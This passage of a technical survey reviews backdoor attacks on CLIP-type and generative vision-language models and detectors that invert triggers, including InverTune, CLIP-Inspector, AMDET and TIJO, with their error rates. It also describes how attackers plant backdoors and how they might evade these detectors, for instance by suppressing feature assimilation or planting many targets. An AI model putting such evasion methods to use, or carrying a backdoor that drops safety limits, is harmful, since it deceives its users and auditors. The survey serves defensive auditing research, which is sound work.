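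All the targets were also ImageNet classes, so the fixed label list again included the true target. InverTune argues that a similar label would work if the true target were missing from the list. The paper tests this on Liang's BadCLIP by giving the later steps of the method a wrong target. With "agaric", the repaired model gave the attacker's answer on 0.97% of triggered images, almost as low as with the true target, "mushroom". The rate was 49.4% with "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, and 78.9% with "bee". A phrase such as "on a table", or a person's name, may have no similar label among ImageNet's animals and objects.

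Once InverTune has a target, it searches for a mask and pattern that move images towards the target text. Other loss terms keep the image's embedding close to the original, preserve the image's appearance and limit the size of the mask. The recovered triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images, four to nine percentage points less often than the planted ones. The recovered pattern appeared in the correct corner for the three patch attacks but looked irregular for the others, so in those cases the search activated the backdoor without recovering the planted trigger.

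InverTune then removes the backdoor by fine-tuning only the neurons whose activations differ most with and without the recovered trigger. For Liang's BadCLIP, this cut the planted trigger's success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. The best of four competing defences left the success rate at 17.8%. Skipping the trigger search and using the universal perturbation for the repair reduced the rate only to 54.3%, because the perturbation reveals the target but doesn't activate the backdoor in the same way as the trigger.

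*InverTune* also tests two attacks trained against its search. Under the more effective one, the recovered trigger worked on only 63.5% of images, but InverTune still identified the target, and its repair cut the planted trigger's success rate to 0.01%. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes a later attack on the encoder and reports near-perfect success across 19 defences with 0.3% of the training data poisoned.

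InverTune assumes that the model has a backdoor, so these results include no false-alarm rate. In a test on one clean CLIP model, the suspected target varied between runs, with "wool" in one and "desktop computer" in another, and the recovered triggers worked on less than 0.2% of images. InverTune suggests that this difference from backdoored models could help with detection, but one clean model is very little evidence.

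### Testing a tuned model class by class

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a company has outsourced its prompt tuning. The company knows which classes it ordered, so an auditor can search for a trigger one class at a time. The auditor needs the model's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures of unrelated things.

For each class c, CLIP-Inspector looks for one faint pattern δ that makes the model assign every picture to that class. It minimises the margin loss

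L(δ) = −average over x of [ s_c(x + δ) − max s_k(x + δ) ]

where s_c is the model's score for class c and the maximum is over all other classes k. No pixel may change by more than 4/255 of the full brightness range. Suppose the model gives a picture of a dog a score of 25 for "dog", 20 for "cat" and 18 for "horse". In a search for "cat", the loss for this picture is 5, the gap between "cat" and its strongest rival. It becomes negative once "cat" is ahead. The score for "horse" doesn't matter unless "horse" becomes the strongest rival.

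The search starts from random noise and takes 32 steps, each on a small batch of pictures. After every step it cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Like SmoothInv, CLIP-Inspector can't judge classes by trigger size. It uses the pattern's success rate on held-out pictures and the average loss during the search, and combines them in a class score:

S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c)

Each z is how many standard deviations the class is from the average of all classes. A planted target should have a high success rate and a low loss, so both terms raise its score. CLIP-Inspector standardises the scores S(c) in the same way and flags the model if any class reaches 2.

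With 50 classes, a threshold of 2 looks too low. If the scores followed a normal distribution, at least one class would exceed it in about two-thirds of clean models. But according to its supplement, *CLIP-Inspector* also treats a score as invalid if the recovered trigger works on fewer than half the pictures. This may prevent many false alarms. In the models for Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, the trigger recovered for the target class worked on 73% to 99% of pictures if the model was backdoored and on 7.5% if it was clean.

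### How well it worked

Jindal and colleagues built one clean and four backdoored models for each of ten datasets. The backdoors were Bai's BadCLIP, Blended, WaNet and SIBA, an attack that makes small changes to about 3% of the pixels. CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of the 50 models, with an AUROC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance, and Pixel Backdoor had one of 0.687. The table shows how often each method identified the true target.

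| Attack (10 models each) | CLIP-Inspector | Pixel Backdoor | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Blended | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| SIBA | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| WaNet | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The detector misjudged three models, a clean one for aircraft types and two backdoored ones for textures and satellite images. Jindal and colleagues attribute the errors to CLIP's own trouble telling these classes apart. Since 40 of the 50 models were backdoored, a detector that flagged every model would have been right 80% of the time. One false alarm among ten clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

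Neural Cleanse failed because it could change the image as much as it needed. In the Caltech101 tests, it found a trigger that worked on more than 99% of pictures for the target class, even in the clean model, and mask size didn't reliably separate planted targets from ordinary classes. CLIP-Inspector limits pixel changes, which makes most ordinary classes unreachable. This limit seems to matter more than the margin loss. On BadCLIP models from four datasets, the recovered triggers for the target class worked on 91% of pictures with the margin loss and 81% with ordinary cross-entropy. With either loss, triggers for other classes worked on about 5%. Jindal and colleagues didn't give the two older methods the same limit, so the comparison doesn't show how well those methods would do with it.

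The recovered patterns acted much like the planted triggers. When the team fine-tuned the backdoored models on correctly labeled pictures carrying the recovered pattern, the planted triggers' average success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, with no loss of accuracy. The success rate was still 64.6% after fine-tuning on clean pictures and 47.0% after fine-tuning with a pattern recovered for the wrong class.

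### An attacker who narrows the trigger

Jindal and colleagues also built an adaptive version of Bai's BadCLIP. After planting the backdoor as usual, the attacker trains the model to give the correct label when random noise has been added to the trigger. Like GRASP, this aims to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

This lowered the success rate of the attacker's planted trigger from about 98% to 64% on the classes used in training, and from 97% to 48% on new ones. The recovered triggers worked on about 70% of pictures on average. In the ImageNet model, the recovered trigger worked on 99%, far more than the planted one.

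According to the supplement, CLIP-Inspector still found the backdoor in eight of the ten models. It missed the satellite model, where the score was too low, and a model for human actions, where the score was invalid because the recovered trigger worked on only 31% of pictures. But the recovered trigger for the texture model worked on just under 32%. If that score is also invalid, CLIP-Inspector found the backdoor in seven models.

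Testing one attack at one strength can't establish the supplement's conclusion that any adaptation to avoid detection would inevitably harm the attacker. The added noise was large, with a standard deviation of half the maximum pixel change, and less noise might harm the attacker less. GRASP did little harm to backdoors in ordinary classifiers. The attacker also didn't train against the class scores that CLIP-Inspector uses to flag a model.

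An attacker could also plant backdoors for many classes, which already defeats Neural Cleanse's outlier test. Suppose 11 of 50 classes had equally strong backdoors and the other 39 looked equally clean. Each backdoored class would score √(39/11), or about 1.9, and the model would pass.

### What made the test easier

The auditor in these tests searched at most 50 classes, and the true target was always among them. For datasets with 37 or 47 classes, the search covered every class. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a random sample of 50 would include the target only one time in twenty. Searching all 1,000 is feasible, since 50 classes take less than an hour on a large GPU. At that speed, searching CLIP's whole vocabulary could take about 41 days, so for an encoder with no fixed classes, the auditor would first need a method like SEER or InverTune to suggest targets.

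The search limit of 4/255 is the same limit that Bai and colleagues set for their trigger. An auditor wouldn't normally know the attacker's limit, and a looser search limit could let the search succeed on ordinary classes too. But the limits don't have to match. The Blended and SIBA triggers change pixels by more than 4/255, and CLIP-Inspector still identified the target in all 20 of those models, presumably because a fainter pattern was enough to activate the backdoor. It also flagged three models with blended triggers planted in the image encoder. Jindal and colleagues didn't test it on Liang's BadCLIP, whose optimized patch is a different kind of trigger.

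They also didn't test semantic triggers, where the backdoor responds to something meaningful in the scene, such as a particular object, rather than to a fixed pattern of pixels. They note that nobody had yet demonstrated such an attack on CLIP. An object can appear at any size, angle or position. A pattern that changes each pixel by at most 4/255 also can't depict it clearly, so the search would have to find some other pattern that activates the same backdoor.

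## Telling planted triggers from natural ones

A search can find a pattern that sends almost every input to the same output even when nobody planted it. Neural Cleanse, for example, found one in a clean CLIP model. Ordinary training leaves many patterns that behave like triggers, so a detector needs a way to tell them apart from planted ones.

### Faint patterns that fool clean models

InverTune's search begins with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a model on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by starting from a blank one and going through 10,000 images one at a time. If the pattern didn't change an image's label, they added the smallest change that did, then cut the pattern back to a limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255. On six ImageNet classifiers, the patterns changed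 the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images.

The search wasn't targeted at any particular label, but most of the altered images ended up in a few dominant ones. InverTune could therefore mistake a dominant label in a clean model for an attacker's target.

CLIP-type models have the same weakness. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimized one pattern against up to 64 CLIP encoders, concentrating on those it had not yet fooled. The pattern also fooled other CLIP encoders and vision-language models that use CLIP to process images. A targeted version of the search raises the similarity between every altered image and a text the attacker chooses. An auditor who suspects a particular target text would optimize the same quantity, so finding a pattern that works isn't by itself evidence of tampering. Huang and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 12/255, three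 times CLIP-Inspector's limit, and a tighter limit may exclude many such patterns.

Single words can do the same to text models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they put "nobody" at the start of the second sentence, a normally trained model switched from "entailment" to "contradiction" on 99.43% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow. They found that words like this reflect known biases in the training data.

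### Natural triggers in ordinary classifiers

Universal perturbations are faint and needn't lead to a chosen label. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns closer to an attacker's trigger, meaning any fixed transformation that sends images to a chosen label without changing what a person sees in them. They downloaded 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers, searched each for natural counterparts of known attacks, and found 315. Neural Cleanse found 24, and the best of the three existing scanners they tried found 65.

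In one ImageNet classifier, a natural trigger patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.82% of the validation images to a single label. A planted patch in a poisoned ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image. A rule that treats the smallest trigger as the planted one would pick the wrong patch here.

The table shows how well six types of natural trigger worked on 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each model, Tao and colleagues report the best result over several target labels. They limited each natural trigger to the size of its planted counterpart.

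| Type of trigger | Average success rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88% | 76–96% |
| Blended | 86% | 61–100% |
| SIG | 69% | 39–86% |
| Instagram filter | 68% | 30–94% |
| Input-aware | 58% | 37–82% |
| WaNet | 32% | 19–46% |

Warps seem to be an exception partly because Tao and colleagues tightly constrained their search. Clean models responded only weakly to the warps they found, but BEAGLE's more flexible search found warp-like changes that worked on 80% of images in clean CIFAR-10 models. The total of 315 also includes some unsurprising cases, such as a type of trigger that replaces half the image with half of another picture, which would change most classifiers' answers.

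They also found natural triggers in the frequencies of an image, with an average success rate of 89.4% across 20 clean models. An auditor who searched an image's amplitudes for a FreqDoor trigger might therefore find a natural trigger in a clean model.

Most natural triggers seem to come from the training data. When Tao and colleagues built triggers to work on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once and tried them on five others, most still worked on more than 70% of images. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) similarly attributes natural triggers in language models for program code to spurious correlations that the models can learn from untampered data. One test is therefore to try a trigger on clean models trained on similar data. If it works on them too, it is probably natural. By contrast, the patch planted in Feng and colleagues' encoder had little effect on a clean one.

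### How much natural triggers matter

Evaluators in the TrojAI programme found a clearer gap between natural and planted triggers. Reese and colleagues describe a test on traffic-sign classifiers in which the evaluators optimized patches to resemble the planted polygons in size and position. Patches unrelated to a planted trigger never worked on more than 80% of images, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. The evaluators concluded that natural triggers weren't distorting the competition's scores.

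That result depends on knowing the size of the planted trigger. Larger patches often succeeded on both clean and backdoored models. The evaluators also ran the test on a round in which false alarms were rare. Only one of its 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half of the teams, compared with 4% to 14% of the clean models in most rounds. In several rounds, the misjudged models tended to have received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small perturbations.

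An earlier round had been much harder. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of that round's 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Some of these models had to tell apart two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so a patch resembling that symbol was enough to make a model mistake one sign for the other. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, the largest size planted in that round, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

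EX-RAY tries to tell planted triggers from natural ones by comparing features inside the network. In one clean ImageNet classifier, a small patch showing a junco's eye and beak made the network label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. EX-RAY first finds the smallest set of features whose values, when swapped between juncos and hummingbirds, also swap the labels. It then does the same for plain hummingbirds and hummingbirds with the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch consists of ordinary junco features, and EX-RAY treats it as natural.

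On models from three TrojAI rounds, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false positives but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker could probably evade EX-RAY by building a trigger from the target class's features. EX-RAY also needs clean examples of the victim and target classes, so it can't be used as is on a text encoder, which has no classes.

For an auditor deciding whether to trust a supplier, the main question is whether a trigger was planted. Liu and colleagues argued that natural triggers are inevitable when classes look alike, and that nobody should blame a model's creators for them. Some researchers question whether the distinction matters. A year after Liu's paper, Tao and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can exploit a natural trigger just as easily as a planted one, without poisoning anything, which is a good reason to repair both.

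### AMDET: searching the text encoder

*Assimilation Matters* applies trigger inversion to the text encoders of CLIP-type models, where the trigger is a word or phrase. In one example, the encoder maps any text containing the token "V" to the embedding of "cat".

The detector, AMDET, looks for feature assimilation, a side effect of such backdoors. A text encoder produces one output vector for each token. When a prompt contains the trigger, these vectors become very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. AMDET's designers attribute this to attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others. Most attention in a clean encoder goes to the marker that opens the text, but in a backdoored one it goes to the trigger, whose content then spreads to all the other tokens.

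Because words can't change in small steps, AMDET inserts an adjustable vector v after the opening marker, where a word's embedding would normally go, and optimizes v by gradient descent. Over 4,000 ordinary prompts, it minimises

−A(v) + λ·D(v) + γ·R(v)

The first term, the assimilation loss, favours a v that makes the output vectors of a prompt's tokens similar to each other, as measured by A. The second, the deviation loss, uses D, the similarity between the prompt's embeddings with and without v. Lowering D favours a v that changes the encoded meaning. The third, the anchor loss, uses R, the similarity between the outputs of the suspect model and a reference model, such as the official CLIP, when both receive the same prompt with v. Lowering R favours a v that affects the two models differently. The weights λ and γ balance the three terms.

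The vector v that AMDET recovers needn't correspond to any word, so AMDET doesn't reveal the attacker's phrase. It can reveal the target, because an image generator that uses the encoder will draw what v represents. For CLIP models with a target text, v's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the real trigger's output. For SigLIP, a related model with a different training loss, the average was only about 0.5.

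### A trigger-like feature in OpenAI's CLIP

AMDET's search also found a vector with backdoor-like effects in the text encoder of OpenAI's official CLIP, which the paper assumes to be clean. Adding the vector to different prompts for an image generator produced nearly the same picture each time. The paper compares the vector to a universal adversarial perturbation.

To filter out such features, AMDET examines how the loss curves around v. It computes the loss on a grid of points in two perpendicular directions and estimates the curvature at each point. In a bowl such as x² + y², the loss curves upwards in both directions, so both values are positive. In a saddle such as x² − y², one is positive and the other negative. AMDET flags the model only if at least 80% of the values across the grid are positive. Adding v must also make the tokens of nearly all test prompts alike and substantially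 change their embeddings.

The designers argue that an attacker's training creates a smooth bowl in the loss around the trigger, whereas a natural feature has no such training behind it. This argument isn't fully convincing, because AMDET minimises the same loss in clean and backdoored models, so its search should tend to end near a minimum in both. The filter also examines only two of the many directions in which v can vary. Only the experiments can therefore show whether it works.

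*Assimilation Matters* tests different cut-offs for the share of positive values. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming half the test models were clean.

| Minimum share of positive values | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.4% | 100% | 58% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 100% | 45% |
| 80% | 75.7% | 97.3% | 31% |
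| 90% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 25% |

A stricter filter rejects more features from clean models, but even the strictest setting flags a quarter of those models. It also starts to miss real backdoors.

### Results on 3,600 models

AMDET did better in its main test, where its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.9%. The test covered 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones from the CLIP, SigLIP and LongCLIP families (LongCLIP is a version of CLIP for longer texts). The planted triggers were one to 15 tokens long, and the target was either a text or an image. A scan took less than six minutes on average.

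AMDET's errors differed between model families. With text targets, it had 87.3% precision and 91.7% recall on CLIP, and 88.3% precision and 98.0% recall on LongCLIP. On SigLIP, it raised no false alarms but caught only 79.7% of the backdoors.

All the clean models had the same kind of fine-tuning, on captions from the COCO photo collection. Real repositories hold models trained in many ways, and a detector's false-alarm rate can change with the training recipe. Khilar found this with the method that reads a model's weights, which raised no false alarms under the original recipe but flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes solved the problem, which was discovered only by testing a second recipe.

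### Why AMDET needs a clean reference model

AMDET's recall fell to zero without the anchor loss. The search probably settled on natural features, which the curvature filter rejected, and never reached the planted trigger. The filter can't direct the search towards that trigger.

AMDET therefore can't check the first release of a model family, because there is no earlier version to use as the reference. Comparing the model with itself wouldn't help, since the two outputs would always be identical and the anchor loss would give the search no direction. A model from another family is a poor substitute, because separately trained encoders can represent the same text with unrelated vectors.

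The reference model must also be clean. If someone had planted a backdoor in the original CLIP before a user fine-tuned the model, the trigger would work in both versions and produce similar outputs. The anchor loss would then steer the search away from the trigger. AMDET is therefore best suited to finding a backdoor added later to a trusted model.

### Attackers who know the method

AMDET's designers tested an attacker who tries to suppress feature assimilation by penalizing similarity among the output vectors of triggered prompts while planting the backdoor. They trained 75 backdoored models at each penalty strength. At the highest strength, the backdoor still worked 97.5% of the time and AMDET's recall was 97.1%, almost the same as without the penalty.

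The backdoor still worked so well in this test that the designers could have increased the penalty until either detection or the backdoor failed. They don't report how much the penalty reduced assimilation. If the reduction was small, the test shows little about an attacker who avoids assimilation.

The penalty also did not target the curvature filter. An attacker could try to make the loss around the trigger uneven, so that AMDET would reject the planted trigger as a natural feature. GRASP already reshapes the loss around image triggers, but nobody appears to have tried a similar attack on AMDET.

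All the planted triggers were fixed and universal, so the same words replaced the meaning of any text with one target. Such a complete replacement naturally causes assimilation. A backdoor that changed only one detail, such as turning "dog" into "cat" while keeping the rest of the caption, might not make the tokens alike at all.

### What the false alarms would mean in practice

In a test on 300 backdoored and 300 clean models, AMDET detected 275 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 40 of the clean ones, or about 13%. These figures match the main results for CLIP with text targets.

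Suppose an auditor scans 1,000 CLIP text encoders, ten of which have a backdoor. At the same rates, AMDET would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 132 of the 990 clean models. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for even half of its flags to be right. At the 31% rate implied by the test of the curvature filter, there would be about 310 false alarms.

AMDET's results on SigLIP are more promising. It raised no false alarms, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1% if that test also used 300 clean models per setting. In a similar repository of SigLIP encoders, AMDET would then find about eight of the ten backdoors and raise at most about ten false alarms, provided the clean models resembled those in the test.

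Checking the flagged CLIP models with a second detector would help if the two detectors made independent mistakes. If the second detector were also as accurate as the first, about eight real backdoors and 18 false alarms would remain. But if a natural feature caused a false alarm, a second search could easily find the same feature and flag the model again.

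## Models that answer in free text and read two kinds of input

A generative vision-language model has no list of labels to search, and an attacker can make any text the target. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, ten-token targets. Most of them are gibberish, but even if only 30 tokens made sense at each position, about 600 trillion targets would remain.

If the auditor knows the target, the loss is easy to write. The model generates one token at a time, so the loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of the target's tokens, each given the tokens before it:

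L = −Σ_i log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), x′, q)

Here y_i is the i-th token of the target, x′ is the image with the candidate trigger and q is the user's prompt. An auditor can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, but a text trigger is harder to find this way.

SEER can optimize the target together with the trigger because CLIP represents a whole text as one vector, which a generated answer doesn't have. Some methods for text-only language models try to infer the target, but the experiments on generative vision-language models described here mostly assume that the searcher already knows the target.

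### A trigger in two parts

Older models for visual question answering choose from a fixed list of answers, so an auditor can still test each answer as a possible target. The auditor can use these models to test the other difficulty, searching two kinds of input at once.

The dual-key backdoor needs both a small patch in the image and a particular word in the question. If only one is present, the model answers normally. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) tries to detect such backdoors in TrojVQA, a collection of more than 800 clean and backdoored question-answering models. Four of the researchers had also helped to design the attack.

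Searching for the patch or the word alone should fail because even the correct one doesn't change the answer without the other. TIJO therefore searches for both together.

The design of these models makes the image half of the search difficult. An object detector picks out 36 regions of the image and describes each with a feature vector. A second network combines these vectors with the question and chooses the answer. When Sur and colleagues optimized a patch in the pixels, the detector didn't always pick a region that contained it. Forcing the detector to include the patch didn't help, because a random starting patch produced few useful features and the gradients vanished.

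TIJO bypasses the detector by adding a pattern v directly to the feature vectors of all 36 regions. For each possible answer t, it minimises

the average of CE(t, f(w + q, D(x) + v)) over a small set of images and questions

where f is the question-answering network, D(x) is the detector's output for image x, and w is a candidate word placed before the question q. At each step, the search adjusts v along the gradient and replaces w with the vocabulary word that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most. It stops after 15 steps and moves on to the next answer. The lowest loss over all answers becomes the model's score.

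The table shows the AUROC for three kinds of backdoor. The patches in the middle column are plain coloured squares, while the dual-key column also includes patches that the attacker optimized.

| Search | Word trigger | Patch trigger | Dual-key trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIJO, text only | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| TIJO, image only | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| TIJO, both | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| DBS (text) | 0.89 | – | 0.48 |
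| Neural Cleanse (image) | – | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| TABOR (image) | – | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Searching both inputs greatly improved results on dual-key backdoors and barely worsened them on simpler ones. The joint search scored higher when the dual-key patch was a plain square (0.97) than when the attacker had optimized it (0.86).

Sur and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide from the scores whether a model had a backdoor. The training used labelled models from the same collection, and an ordinary auditor wouldn't have those labelled models. The classifier was right about 86% of the time on dual-key backdoors. The best single cut-off on the loss, chosen using the correct labels, was right 82% of the time. Sur and colleagues left attacks designed to evade TIJO for future work.

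### What the joint search recovered

TIJO recovered the exact trigger word in about 76% of the dual-key models. Some of its misses were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder" and "horrifying" for "terrifying". Others, such as "nasa" for "stool", had no obvious connection to the planted word.

TIJO did much worse on the patch than on the word. The pattern v exists only in the detector's features, so Sur and colleagues tried to build a real patch that would make the detector produce it. Combined with the recovered word, these patches activated the dual-key backdoor on an average of 0% to 27% of inputs, depending on the architecture and the type of planted patch, and usually on less than 10%. The feature patterns worked on 26% to 98% of inputs. TIJO can therefore flag a model and often recover the word, but it usually can't produce a patch that activates the backdoor.

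Searching in feature space also makes false triggers easier to find. The joint search found patterns that changed the answers of clean models too, so a recovered trigger's success rate barely distinguished backdoored models from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. The loss was more informative, but some clean models still had a loss close to zero. Sur and colleagues call these cases natural trojans.

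Newer vision-language models have no object detector between the pixels and the answer, which removes one of TIJO's obstacles. But they also lack the list of answers that TIJO depends on.

### Five kinds of target

*BackdoorVLM* tests 12 attacks on two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with about 1% of the training data poisoned. The table shows how often three simple triggers worked on LLaVA for each of the benchmark's five kinds of target. The overlay is a blended trigger.

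| Target | Text trigger | Image patch | Image overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse with a stock sentence | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% |
| Append the attacker's text to a normal answer | 100.0% | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| Drop safety limits | 99.7% | 32.3% | 95.4% |
| Swap one concept for another | 73.0% | 17.1% | 70.2% |
| Describe every image as one chosen image | 98.4% | 0.6% | 93.8% |

These targets pose different problems for an auditor writing a loss. Refusals often use similar wording, so a short list of candidate sentences might be enough. An appended advertisement could say anything, and it follows an ordinary answer that differs from image to image. A model that drops its safety limits will answer each harmful request differently, so the auditor would need a second model to judge the answers, or a rough target such as the opening words of a compliant reply.

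Finding a swapped concept requires guessing both the original concept and its replacement, and a thousand common concepts give 999,000 ordered pairs. In the last case, the triggered answers all describe the attacker's picture, but their wording can vary with the question.

The benchmark also suggests where triggers are likely to be. Text triggers were the most reliable, and when an attack combined text with an image, the text trigger usually overwhelmed the image trigger. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the models giving more weight to written instructions than to images. The patch hardly worked on either model. The overlay worked well on LLaVA, but on Qwen it worked on only 30% to 72% of inputs, depending on the target.

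Image patches can work as triggers if the attacker also controls the training procedure. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) measured a 98.2% success rate for TrojVLM, an attack of this kind. But an attacker who can only contribute training data has good reason to put the trigger in the text, where gradient search is weakest. The question is then whether an auditor could still detect a text trigger by searching the image.

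### Reaching a text backdoor through the image

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this as an attack they call backdoor infection (*Under the Skin*, October 2026). They start with a vision-language model backdoored using text alone and look for an image that activates the same backdoor.

The attack exploits the fact that, in many of these models, the language model reads the image vectors from the projection module and the word vectors as one sequence. Suppose the word "OpenAI" makes a model answer "Stupid". If part of an image produces nearly the same vector as "OpenAI", the language model may respond as if the word were in the prompt.

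To test the idea without having to find such an image, Wang, Yang and colleagues put the trigger's vectors directly into 10% of the positions that normally hold image content. The effect varied widely between models. In InternVL-3 (2B), four backdoors that make the model refuse were active on 12–28% of prompts with a plain black image and no trigger, and on 75–97% with the inserted vectors. In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B), the same four kinds of backdoor went from 4–9% to only 3–20%.

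A version of Llama 3.2 hardly changed. It keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence and feeds them to the language model through a separate mechanism, cross-attention. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest this design as a possible defence.

They then searched for real images by taking 100 photographs for each of eight backdoored models, pairing each photograph with the prompt "Describe the image." and optimizing its pixels for up to 500 steps. One search sends gradients through the whole model and minimizes a loss on the output. The other uses only the vision encoder and the projection module, and moves the image's vectors towards those of the known trigger. For the largest model, each step of the second search takes about one-twentieth as much computation as a step of the first.

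The table shows the share of photographs for which each search succeeded. The third column shows how often the model produced the target behaviour without any trigger, in a separate test that used a black image and different prompts.

| Backdoored model | Target behaviour | Without a trigger | Whole-model search | Encoder search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Negative sentiment | 4% | Timed out | Timed out |
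| Gemma 3 (4B) | Refusal | 5% | Timed out | 4% |
| InternVL-3 (1B) | Negative sentiment | 47% | 71% | 48% |
| InternVL-3 (2B) | Refusal | 12% | 24% | 83% |
| InternVL-3 (8B) | Refusal | 13% | Timed out | 4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | Negative sentiment | 21% | Timed out | Timed out |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | Negative sentiment | 2% | Timed out | Timed out |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B) | Refusal | 34% | 100% | 100% |

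The whole-model search succeeded on three models and the encoder search on five, though on two of those five it worked for only four photographs out of 100. So an image can activate a backdoor that the attacker planted only in text, but searching for such an image is unreliable even for someone who knows the target.

The successes may also overstate how well the method works. Two of the three models on which the whole-model search worked, InternVL-3 (1B) and LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B), already showed the target behaviour on a third or more of the trigger-free prompts in the other test. Optimization is easier when the model is already close to the target behaviour, so a well-hidden backdoor would presumably be harder to find. Eight models are too few to confirm this pattern.

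### An auditor who knows neither trigger nor target

The search that needs less compute is of little use in an audit because it requires the trigger's vectors. An auditor who already knew the trigger could test it by typing it into the prompt.

The whole-model search doesn't need the trigger, so it is closer to what an auditor could use. If it worked reliably, it would ease the third condition, because the auditor could search over continuous pixel values to find a backdoor planted in discrete words. But the auditor would still have to supply a target. For LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B), 500 steps take about 116,000 trillion operations, or 19 minutes on hardware that sustains 100 trillion operations a second. Testing 1,000 candidate target sentences, a tiny fraction of those possible, on a single photograph would take about two weeks.

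A failed search wouldn't show that a model has no backdoor. The whole-model search found nothing in five of the eight models, even though all eight had backdoors and the searchers knew the targets.

A successful search is also hard to interpret, because clean vision-language models are vulnerable to optimized images too, including Huang and colleagues' universal pattern. AnyDoor, a 2024 attack, optimizes a universal image pattern at test time so that a chosen phrase triggers the attacker's output, without poisoning the training data. Wang, Yang and colleagues optimized each photograph separately, and this comparison included only backdoored models, so it gives no false-alarm rate. An auditor would therefore need to run the same search, with the same target and step limit, on clean models of the same family.

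### Targets that change with the image

The loss at the start of this section also assumes that the attacker wants the same text every time. Tran and Nguyen designed Phantasia, published in April 2026, to avoid fixed outputs. The attacker chooses a hidden question, and when the trigger is present, the model answers that question instead of the user's. In their tests, the trigger was faint random noise. For models answering questions about images, the hidden question was "What colors are most prominent in this image?"

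With the trigger added, a photograph of a fire engine might produce the answer "red" and one of a beach "blue and yellow". Each answer fits its picture, so it looks like an ordinary misunderstanding. A search for a trigger that makes the model answer "red" for every image would reject the planted trigger, which produces "red" only when the picture is red. The backdoor that shifts each traffic sign to the next label causes the same problem, but in that case the auditor can search a finite list of class pairs.

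An auditor who guessed the hidden question r could give each image its own target:

L = −average over x of log p(a_r(x) | x′, q)

where a_r(x) is the model's answer to r about the clean image x. This turns the search over possible answers into a search over possible questions, which is also unlimited. The auditor could instead look for any pattern that changes the model's answers, but ordinary adversarial patterns do that as well. InverTune gets round this on CLIP by looking for the class that gains the most images, but with Phantasia no single answer need gain much.

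Exact wording would be a problem even if the guess were right. On Flickr8k captions, where the hidden instruction was to write an advertising slogan, every triggered output followed the instruction, according to an automatic evaluation. But only 20% counted as successes on a measure of textual similarity to the expected output. On two datasets of questions about images, the rates on that measure were 55% and 73%.

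Tran and Nguyen tested Phantasia against two defences they had adapted from other kinds of model. ONION-R removes words that make an output read unnaturally. It cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8%, but had no effect on Phantasia. STRIP-P mixes other pictures into an incoming image and checks whether the output varies as much as it should. It caught Phantasia when the hidden question called for a different kind of answer from the user's, such as two words instead of a full caption, and missed it when the formats matched. Neither defence searches for a trigger, and both need triggered inputs or their outputs, so they can't detect a backdoor at the model level.

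### A backdoor the attacker can reprogram

In most attacks, the target is fixed by the time the auditor receives the model. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a backdoor whose target the attacker can choose after training.

One way to plant a trigger is to paste a small picture into the top left corner of some training images and replace each image's caption with a description of the small picture. Because the small pictures vary, the model can't memorise a single trigger and caption, so it learns to describe whatever is in the corner and ignore the rest of the image.

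A visible picture in the corner would reveal the attack, so the attacker replaces it with faint noise or a meaningless-looking patch. The attacker optimizes this trigger until a public vision encoder produces nearly the same features for it as for the original picture. To get a new output, the attacker only needs a picture of the desired content, which an image generator can supply.

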